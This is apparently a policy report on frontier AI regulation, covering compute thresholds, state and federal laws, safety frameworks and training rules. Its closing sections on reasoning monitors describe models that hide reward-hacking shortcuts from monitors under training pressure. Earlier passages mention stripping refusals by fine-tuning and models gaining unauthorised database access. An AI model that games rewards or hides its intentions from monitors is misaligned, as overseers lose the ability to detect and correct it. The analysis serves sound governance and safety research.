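| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 operations | Two higher tiers, based on revenue and AI spending |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, set by decree | None |
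| Michigan H.B. 4668 (bill) | More than $5 million in computing costs | More than $100 million in computing costs over 12 months |

The EU's AI Act sets duties at two levels of training compute. Developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 operations have basic duties on documentation and copyright. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the burden of showing this is on the developer.

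In California, New York and Illinois, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must report on new models and serious safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers must also publish a safety framework. CSIS treats California's $500 million revenue test as a condition for any coverage, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws use revenue only to determine which developers are large. A well-funded startup with no sales therefore still has to report if it trains a model above the compute threshold.

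The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill, counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, so a startup below that threshold would have avoided every duty. ArcaMax reported that the heavier duties in that draft began at $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, removed the revenue test from the bottom tier and added research spending to the criteria for the tiers above it.

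| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit; federal registration |
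| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

The revenue and spending figures are totals for the preceding 36 months and include affiliates. A company's tier depends on these totals as of the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company would move up much sooner than under SB 53. It would then have 90 days to publish its framework, although no framework would be due until a year after the bill became law. The bill would allow emergency stop orders against companies in all three tiers.

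The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the upper tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", but a company must also meet the revenue test. A laboratory that spends $5 billion from investors and sells nothing would stay in the bottom tier, where it would not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit. Any company with a popular product would easily meet the revenue test of $50 million over three years, so the gap is narrow. But it exempts secretive, research-only laboratories, which the public knows least about. Removing the revenue test from the "large" tier would close the gap.

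The bill also allows the Commerce Department to raise its thresholds but not lower them. This protects companies from a regulator that gradually extends its reach. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a third of the compute, the department could not lower the thresholds in response without a new act of Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would be even slower to update. Its threshold also starts at 10^26, and Congress would have to approve any new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

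Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The July version would have replaced the states' frontier rules, but Hashim and colleagues report that the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. They mention no change to the tiers. Under the revision, California could still require a safety framework from a company in the bottom federal tier if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

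### How many models the lines cover

The research group Epoch AI estimates how much compute developers used to train notable models. CSIS reports its count for May 2026:

- three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5
- about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26

The EU's threshold covered about eighteen of the models with estimates, six times as many as the American threshold. CSIS concludes that the California and New York laws would in practice cover only two companies, xAI and OpenAI.

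That count is almost certainly too low, because developers often keep their training compute secret and Epoch cannot list a model above the threshold without a basis for an estimate. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, is not among the three. The laws depend on the compute a developer actually used, whether or not outsiders can estimate it, so these counts are best read as minimums. They are also seven months old.

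The gap between the estimates and the likely truth also shows a weakness in enforcement. If a specialised research group cannot tell whether the best-known models exceed 10^26 operations, a state attorney general will struggle to prove that a smaller company failed to declare a model that does. The FRONTIER Act's registration duty would help, but it begins only at the "large" tier, where the companies are already well known. The very large tier probably contains only about five companies. Extending registration to every developer above the compute line would cost little and would show the government who else is training at this scale.

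### Why compute thresholds are becoming less reliable

Training compute was a fairly good stand-in for capability while developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger, but several newer methods increase capability without using much more training compute.

The first is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that the small model acquires many of the same skills at a fraction of the cost. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, then 2 × 10^24 to distil it into a small one. American laws add up the compute used for a model's training run and for later changes to that model, but the small model is a new one, so the large model's compute probably does not count. The small model would then be at one-fiftieth of the threshold.

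An early version of New York's RAISE Act responded to DeepSeek-R1 by covering distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, but DeepSeek trained it mainly through reinforcement learning and then distilled it into smaller versions. The confusion illustrates the problem with naming a technique in a statute. The clause would not apply if a developer found another way to build a small, powerful model, which CSIS thinks is probably why legislators removed it.

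Training methods also become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years. A fixed compute threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover. It would still cover the leading developers, because the compute used to train the most advanced models keeps growing. Efficiency gains are therefore a bigger problem for a law meant to control a particular dangerous capability than for one meant to cover the most advanced companies.

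Finally, developers and users can use more computing power when they run the model. They can let it reason for longer, have it make many attempts and keep the best, or run many copies on parts of the same problem. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example uses about 8 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. A thousand-token answer therefore takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, and a million tokens of reasoning takes a thousand times more. This additional computation does not change the model's training compute, but it may affect whether the model can solve a hard problem. It also makes capability thresholds less clear, because test results depend on how much computing power the tester uses.

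Training compute is useful as a first filter. It is one of the few measures that can trigger a duty before training begins, and a company that trains with 10^26 operations is clearly trying to build a powerful model. Compute works much less well as the only test, because a model trained with less of it may be just as dangerous.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some of these problems disappear if the law applies to a company because of its size or research spending, regardless of how much compute any one model used. Much of the danger comes from how a company behaves overall, including how well it protects its weights and what it lets its models do internally. Its models also share data, code and staff, and it may update them every few weeks, so it can be hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. A company that could avoid a compute threshold by trimming a training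 run by 5% would find it hard to hide $10 billion of spending. Startups and universities can also experiment without checking whether they have crossed a compute threshold.

A spending threshold would cover large companies spending billions on AI that poses little large-scale risk, such as software for driverless cars. A small company could fall below the threshold and still make a dangerous model by distilling or fine-tuning an existing one. Regulators would therefore have to exempt some large companies and designate some small ones, which requires the judgments that a numerical threshold was supposed to avoid.

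The FRONTIER Act uses compute to decide which developers are covered and company size to decide how much they must do. Even in the top tier, a developer has to apply its safety framework only to its frontier models, meaning those above 10^26 operations. A very large developer could therefore distil its best model into a smaller one and release the smaller model outside the framework. A fully company-based law would require the developer to consider every model it builds, with lighter checks for the weaker ones. This seems reasonable for the largest developers, since they already have the staff and the test results.

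### Open-weight and foreign models

American frontier laws use the same thresholds for open-weight models as for closed ones. The EU exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risk. The July FRONTIER Act treats the release of a model's weights as a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a developer that first sold access to a model and later published its weights would have to issue a second report, which makes sense because publication is irreversible.

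Responsibility is less clear once other people change a model's weights. Suppose a startup downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends another 10^23 on fine-tuning it. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with later changes, so on one reading the startup has become a frontier developer, although it did only a 2,000th of the work. That reading may also cover thousands of harmless hobbyists. The European Commission avoids this result by generally treating a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original compute. But removing a model's safety training takes far less compute than that, so the European rule would miss someone who did so.

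These laws also apply to foreign developers. The EU's rules cover any developer that puts a model on the European market, and developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. South Korea also requires large foreign AI companies without an office in the country to appoint a representative. The FRONTIER Act covers any entity operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so it would cover a Chinese company that offers a model to American customers if the model exceeded 10^26 operations.

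Enforcement depends on whether a company has assets or income that the government can reach. If a foreign developer sells subscriptions, the government can cut off its customers and payments. A developer that only publishes weights online may have no staff, property or income in the country, so it can ignore a fine. Its model may also fall below the law's size threshold, as DeepSeek's did.

A government could instead regulate the local companies that host such models and sell access to them. Few laws do this. California and New York impose their frontier duties only on developers, and SB 1047's rules for computing providers concerned only customers who were training models. An American cloud company can therefore offer thousands of customers a powerful foreign model that it did not train without having any duties under either state's frontier law. American developers can fairly complain that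 this puts them at a disadvantage. Extending some duties to large hosts would be better than exempting the developers, though a host knows much less about how the model was built.

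## Requiring companies to publish and follow a safety framework

Laws on frontier AI usually require the companies they cover to write a safety framework and follow it. The framework sets out which dangers a developer tests its models for, which test results trigger which protections, and who decides. These frameworks began as voluntary. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counts twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it described frameworks as an industry best practice but found that some companies reported too little to protect the public. The law makes the commitments in a company's framework binding but lets the company choose them.

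### What SB 53 requires

The main clause applies to large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. According to the text in AGORA, it must describe how the company approaches:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has crossed them
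- applying protections based on the results
- reviewing the results and protections before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and protections
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
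- making sure that its staff carry out these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight

The company must explain how it chooses its thresholds, but the law does not set any. A company that uses no outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so. However, a company that breaks a promise it has published violates the law.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The 30 days seem to run from the change itself, so a company could weaken a promise, release a model the next day, and explain the change weeks later. It is unclear which version would bind the company in the meantime.

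Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model. Because the report can appear at the same time as the model, outsiders may have no chance to object before release.

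SB 53 also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their framework. On a plain reading, it applies to blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

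Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They do not have to send the full version to the state, but they must keep it for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

### Where the other laws differ

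New York's RAISE Act copies most of this text. The amended act, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each matter. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules, and the office may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The office's power to make rules means New York's requirements could become much stricter without a new statute. SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power over what frameworks contain.

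Besides the yearly audit, Illinois requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, according to a pre-enactment text from the Illinois General Assembly. This would make companies easier to compare.

The EU Code of Practice gives the regulator a more direct role. Companies that sign it must assess their framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. Unlike SB 53, the AI Act, which is the law behind the Code, requires developers to reduce systemic risk, so a company cannot be sure of meeting its legal duties just by following a weak framework.

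### Comparing a promise with a company's conduct

Suppose a company's framework includes a test in which biology students attempt laboratory planning exercises, and 20% succeed without AI. The company promises that if a model's help raises this figure above 40%, it will not release the model until the company's filters block at least 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. It tests a new model, and 46% of the students succeed with its help. The filters block only 88% of the requests, but a rival is about to release a similar model, so the company releases its own anyway.

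To show a violation, the regulator needs to know what promise the framework contained at the time of release, how the students did, and how well the filters worked. The students' result was above 40%, so the promise applied, and the company broke it because the filters fell short of 95%. The regulator does not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone misused it. If the company stated in its transparency report that the release followed the framework, that statement would probably be a second violation.

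The regulator would have difficulty getting the numbers, because the public report contains only summaries and the company might redact the filter's score to avoid helping attackers. The regulator would then need an employee to come forward, or enough suspicion to start an investigation. It would also need to identify the right version of the framework. Anthropic, for example, had reached version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy by July 2026, according to the reference list in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

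Small changes to the promise would have removed the violation. If the framework had promised "appropriate safeguards" instead of a 95% filter, the company could have argued that 88% was appropriate. If the framework had set the threshold at 50%, the promise would not have applied. The company could also have raised the threshold from 40% to 50% by publishing a new framework and a justification a week before release. The model and filters would have been the same in each case, so the public would have faced the same danger.

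### Letting companies write their own standards

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could comply with SB 53 while in effect stating that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A company can drop a promise it no longer likes by publishing an updated policy.

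The law may reward vagueness, because a company that promises a filter that is 95% effective gives the regulator something to check, while a rival that does the same work but promises only "appropriate safeguards" takes less legal risk. The fine is unlikely to matter much, since SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. But companies will also want to avoid the embarrassment of a public case and the risk that victims could cite a broken promise in a later lawsuit.

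Supporters reply that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write good standards into a statute. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. Once frameworks are public, researchers can compare them, and customers and employees can press the companies with the weakest ones to improve. The legislature can then turn the best common practices into minimum requirements. SB 53 encourages this by requiring each company to explain how it incorporates outside standards. If a standards body publishes a good test for biological risk, a company that ignores it would be expected to explain why. Courts could also consider rivals' promises when deciding whether a company took ordinary care.

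If the critics are right, promises should become weaker and vaguer as companies revise them, whereas supporters would expect companies to copy each other's best practices and make their promises more precise.

### How frameworks changed in 2025 and 2026

Zhu's study is the best evidence on this question. It traces individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers, and classifies each change by whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. The larger revisions by six of these companies in 2025 and 2026 were as follows:

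| Revision | Year | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI, February to August | 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 | 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
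| xAI, December to June | 2025–26 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This supports the critics, but the figure excludes 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, just under half of all the changes were for the worse. Neither figure weights changes by importance, so a promise to halt a release counts the same as a promise to hold a meeting.

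Google DeepMind had set one threshold for automated AI research at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It later replaced the dates with "historical rates" and dropped the "2x" example, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A regulator could try to check whether progress was twice as fast as in 2020–2024, but would struggle to apply the new wording. Zhu found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds in this way. OpenAI promised in its beta framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change.

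Anthropic's version 3.0 contained the most changes of any revision in the study. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening unilateral commitments, but it did not list the changes one by one. For example, it did not mention that it had removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. That document closely follows SB 53's wording on updates. If it is the framework SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow, Anthropic could break a promise in its better-known policy without violating that requirement, though false statements about catastrophic risk would still be illegal.

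Meta's 2026 revision fits the supporters' argument better. It added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more existing ones than it weakened. Google DeepMind's latest revision also strengthened more commitments than it weakened. These examples show that a company can tighten its framework when the law requires it to follow what it writes, but not that the law caused the improvement.

Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about these changes from the companies' own explanations. Companies published explanations for eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 changes. For 64% of the changes, the explanation did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it did not even mention the type of commitment involved. Weakenings were unclear or missing more often (70%) than strengthenings (52%).

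xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. SB 53 was already in force at the time of the last one, in June 2026. If xAI was a large frontier developer and had made a material modification to its legally required framework, it had to publish a justification. Zhu does not accuse it of a violation, and SB 53 leaves "material modification" undefined, so it is hard to tell whether this duty applied.

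These figures are uncertain because language models did most of the initial classification and no one other than Zhu independently checked it. The models were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Repeated runs gave very consistent results on whether a change weakened a commitment, but less consistent results on whether the company had announced it. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact share that companies failed to announce.

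It is also too early to judge the effect of SB 53. Among revisions with a published explanation, the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78% before 2026 to 72% afterwards, but the share of unclear or missing changes rose from 60% to 67%. These figures come from only three revisions before the law took effect and five after, so the differences could easily reflect which companies happened to revise their frameworks. Companies were already weakening their commitments before the law bound them, so legal risk cannot be the only cause.

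Competition is a plausible cause. A promise to hold back a dangerous model puts a company at a greater disadvantage if its rivals are free to release theirs, and letting each company set its own standard doesn't change that. A weaker promise isn't always worse for safety, because a company may have learned that a test was uninformative or a safeguard did not work. But the evidence so far supports the critics' view that good standards won't emerge by themselves. The supporters are right that disclosure produces useful evidence, since nobody could have counted these changes if the frameworks had been secret.

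Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, would meet most of this requirement. Anthropic published one for its next revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and it showed all five material changes, while the written explanations left two of them unclear or unmentioned. Listing the changes would take companies very little effort. They could still weaken their commitments, but a rule could also require them to publish any weakening 30 days before it takes effect. Regulators and the public would then have a chance to object before the company released a model under the new terms.

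### How much detail to require

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al.), a report on implementing SB 53. It says that risks once considered hypothetical became documented concerns in the year after the law passed. For example, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step but argues that California also needs better ways to evaluate models and assess companies' claims. It is not a neutral outside assessment, because one of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the study on which SB 53 is based and has since joined Anthropic.

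Singer, Bateman and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. Government bodies can verify a company's claims only if its framework is detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company followed it. In the example of the biology students, the framework would need to specify the test, the 40% threshold, the protection and the 95% target, not just include a general commitment to "rigorous testing".

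More detail can also cause problems. A precise description of a filter could help people get around it, and a company that commits to one test may keep using it after a better one appears. Extra pages can make a framework harder to check if they describe the company's committees and values instead of what it will do. A rule-maker could address most of these problems by requiring a measurable condition for each major risk and letting companies send sensitive details to the regulator confidentially. Companies could still replace an outdated test if they explained why the new one was at least as demanding.

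But if the law requires precise promises without setting a minimum, companies can respond by promising less. A company that must state a figure for its filter might choose 70% because it knows it can meet it. Precision makes a framework easier to enforce, but someone other than the company still has to decide whether 70% is good enough.

### Whether disclosure would be enough at the federal level

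Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts SB 53 as a good first step but argues that it would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal law. SB 53 leaves standards to the companies and gives the state no systematic way to check whether they follow their frameworks. Enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and would probably catch only egregious cases. Illinois's audit should partly fill this gap from 2028.

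The group wants a federal agency to have the power to adjust which companies the law covers and what their frameworks must address, because Congress can take years to amend a statute even when most people agree on the change. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so it can correct a weak law fairly quickly. This difference is a good reason not to copy SB 53 word for word in a federal law, since a law meant to gather evidence for better rules is of little use if nobody can change them afterwards.

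Its last objection is that SB 53 provides for no emergency response, even if a company discovers that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk. The statute does lack such a provision, but a company that promised in its framework to withdraw such a model would have to do so.

The group pointed to New York's original RAISE Act as a better example, but legislators have since removed its ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks. As a result, none of the three state laws now sets a minimum level of safety. But California has started to look beyond disclosure. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent verification and emergency shutdown.

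## Setting requirements on how models are trained

Safety frameworks mostly deal with what a developer does after a test reveals a danger. By then the developer has chosen its data, decided what to reward and run the training, and some of those choices are hard to undo. Regulators can set requirements for these choices directly.

### Three ways to write a training rule

A government that wants to reduce models' knowledge of biological weapons could prescribe a technique, such as deleting documents on listed topics from the training data. It could require a result, such as a maximum score on a test of that knowledge. Or it could require a documented process, in which the developer assesses the risk in its data, decides what to do and records its reasons.

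| Form of rule | What an inspector checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The filtering code, the logs and a random sample of the training data | The developer uses the technique and the model is dangerous anyway |
| Result | The model's answers to questions the developer has not seen | The test measures the wrong thing |
| Documented process | The records, and whether staff did what the records describe | The developer carefully documents a bad decision |

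These failures are easy to find. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on a widely used test of hazardous biology knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes "safety pretraining data filtering" that removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work. This filtering would probably satisfy a rule that only required developers to filter for safety and write down how, although the filtering does nothing specific about pathogens.

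Any of the three can be vague or precise, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. Specific rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better, but they are harder to enforce and leave companies unsure what is required. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies apply them, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. This advice assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can design them. Without close oversight, companies would in effect set their own standards.

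### Removing hazardous material from the data

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a few hundred or fewer steps of further training. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is meant to stop the model from learning it at all.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a keyword list to flag documents with at least two terms linked to biological threats, which made up about 8.4% of the main training data. The strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and keep the harmless ones, which reduced deletions in that phase from 9.4% to 5% of the data.

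The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training. Its compute use depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so this percentage should fall as models grow. For a model with 400 billion active parameters, the same method would use about 0.014% as much compute as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences did.

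That is a large improvement, but the obstacle is still small because 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the original training text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins, and the gap widened as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and the computing cost about $80 in the most expensive case. The filter also worked unevenly. When the largest model predicted the effects of mutations, most of the loss was in the retrovirus family, and the family that includes influenza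 showed almost none.

For text, an attacker's main expense may be finding the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biology test and its companion datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering may also improve. *DETER* (2026) combines it with training that suppresses the unwanted subject. In models of about a billion parameters, with ordinary medicine standing in for hazardous knowledge, the amount of text needed to recover the knowledge rose from 0.1 million tokens to 2.09 million.

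Filtering has other limits. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user pastes into the prompt or a search tool retrieves, and none of the defenses O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for behavior, because models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), deleting whole documents can remove a lot of good data along with a few bad passages, and a model that has seen less of a subject may be harder to train to refuse questions about it. The model also becomes less useful to legitimate researchers who work on the filtered subject.

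The case for requiring filtering is therefore strongest for open-weight models, whose developers cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. Even for these models, it would be better to require tests of the resulting model than to require filtering. Before OpenAI released the weights of two models in August 2025, it reused the hazard filters from an earlier model and then fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. If developers had to run this kind of attack before publishing weights, they would measure how dangerous the model could become, which is what the public cares about, and they could choose their own defences.

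### Tests at set points during training

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. A rule could require them to test a checkpoint each time training compute doubles beyond 10^25 operations, which would mean three tests before a run reached 10^26. An inspector could compare the dates of the results with the computing logs. The EU Code of Practice already asks companies to run lighter evaluations at trigger points during development, but lets them choose the points.

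With early tests, a developer can find problems before the model is finished and return to a safer version. The tests can also reveal changes that a single test at the end would miss. Any limit on how fast capabilities may grow would depend on the same measurements. The burden is modest if training continues while staff test a copy, but much greater if the rule makes the developer wait for the results.

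A checkpoint that has only been pretrained just continues text, so it may fail at a task it could do after a little post-training. A sensible rule would require developers to fine-tune the model briefly before each test, and to run further tests during post-training.

### Protecting the weights during development

A thief who copies a model's weights gets nearly everything the developer paid for in training, and the developer can't monitor the thief's use of the model or ban their account. The fine-tuning experiments show that the safeguards built into the model offer little protection.

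A large model's weights can fit on a memory stick. OpenAI's larger open-weight model has 117 billion parameters but takes up only 60.8 gibibytes. Copying a file that size takes about nine minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to ten megabits per second, copying takes more than 14 hours, which gives security staff time to notice. Developers can also encrypt stored weights, give fewer employees access and require two people to approve any transfer.

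A statute that listed such measures would soon be out of date, so it makes more sense to specify which attackers the developer must be able to stop. The EU Code does this, but each company sets its own goal, which must cover outside criminals and insiders. RAND, an American research organisation, published a five-level scale in 2024 that runs from amateur hackers to the most capable states. A rule could name a level on that scale and require an outside team to attempt a theft. A failed attempt would be good evidence that the developer can stop criminals, but weak evidence that it can stop a foreign intelligence service, which has more time and can recruit employees.

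Security probably burdens developers more than any other training requirement, mainly because researchers work with the weights every day and each barrier slows them down. The duty to protect the weights should still begin during pretraining, as it would have under SB 1047, because a half-trained model may already be worth stealing. It can end when the developer publishes the weights. The EU Code also exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download, which avoids wasted effort.

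### Keeping records of data and training changes

Inspectors cannot check compliance with most training rules without records. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data, but none explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had judged the result.

A useful record would list the data sources, the filters and what they removed, every scoring system used in reinforcement learning, and who approved each change. An inspector could then pick a checkpoint and ask the company to show what produced it. If the company also logs a digital fingerprint of each new file, the inspector can later tell whether anyone has altered it.

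The EU AI Act requires developers to document their training methods, main design choices and data, including how they filtered it, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Most companies already log much of this information, so the added cost is largely in organising and storing it. Someone with a complete record could use it to copy the model, so inspectors should read the most sensitive parts on the company's premises.

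### Safety training before any release

A rule could require developers to train a model to refuse dangerous requests before anyone outside the company uses it. Companies do this in different ways. Beam's developer trained a separate model for safety and combined its behavior with that of a more capable model. OpenAI trained its open-weight models to reason about the company's safety policies before answering.

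No training method is clearly best for safety. A team at Google DeepMind was surprised to find that most of the safety-related properties of its Gemini models came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate good answers) rather than reinforcement learning. The team warned that this might not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini.

A rule requiring refusal training should specify how reliably the model must refuse, including when users try to trick it. Complying would cost companies little because they already do this training to sell their products. The rule would add little protection for open-weight models, and it would need an exception for outside researchers who study models before safety training.

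### Rules on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use a second model, called a monitor, to read it for signs of misconduct. In March 2025 an OpenAI study, *CoT Monitoring*, found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only what a model does, and that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor a stronger one. One proposed rule would keep the reasoning informative by forbidding developers from rewarding or punishing a model for what it writes there.

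*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's reasoning can be so revealing. In reinforcement learning, developers usually score only the final result, so a model is not penalized for writing "Let's hack" before it cheats. Penalizing the reasoning gives the model an incentive to leave such statements out.

Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests 30% of the time, while a shortcut, such as writing the expected answers into the program, passes 90% of the time. A pass earns one point, and the developer deducts a point whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut:

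- an honest attempt earns 0.3 points on average
- a shortcut that the model discusses openly loses 0.1
- a shortcut that the model never mentions earns 0.9

If training penalizes shortcuts that a model takes openly but not those it takes silently, silent shortcuts score best, so training reinforces them. Without the penalty, open and silent shortcuts score the same, so the model gains nothing by hiding them.

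Real training does not always go this way. The OpenAI study found that using a monitor's verdict in the reward made models both more capable and better behaved when the pressure was light. Under stronger pressure, the models learned to hide their intentions, according to *The Most Forbidden Technique* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. He argues that developers should never train on the signal they use to catch misbehavior.

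#### Evidence from developers' training runs

Google analysed an existing training run to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

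Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11 to 46. The number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a similar run where the scoring system could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. But this was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

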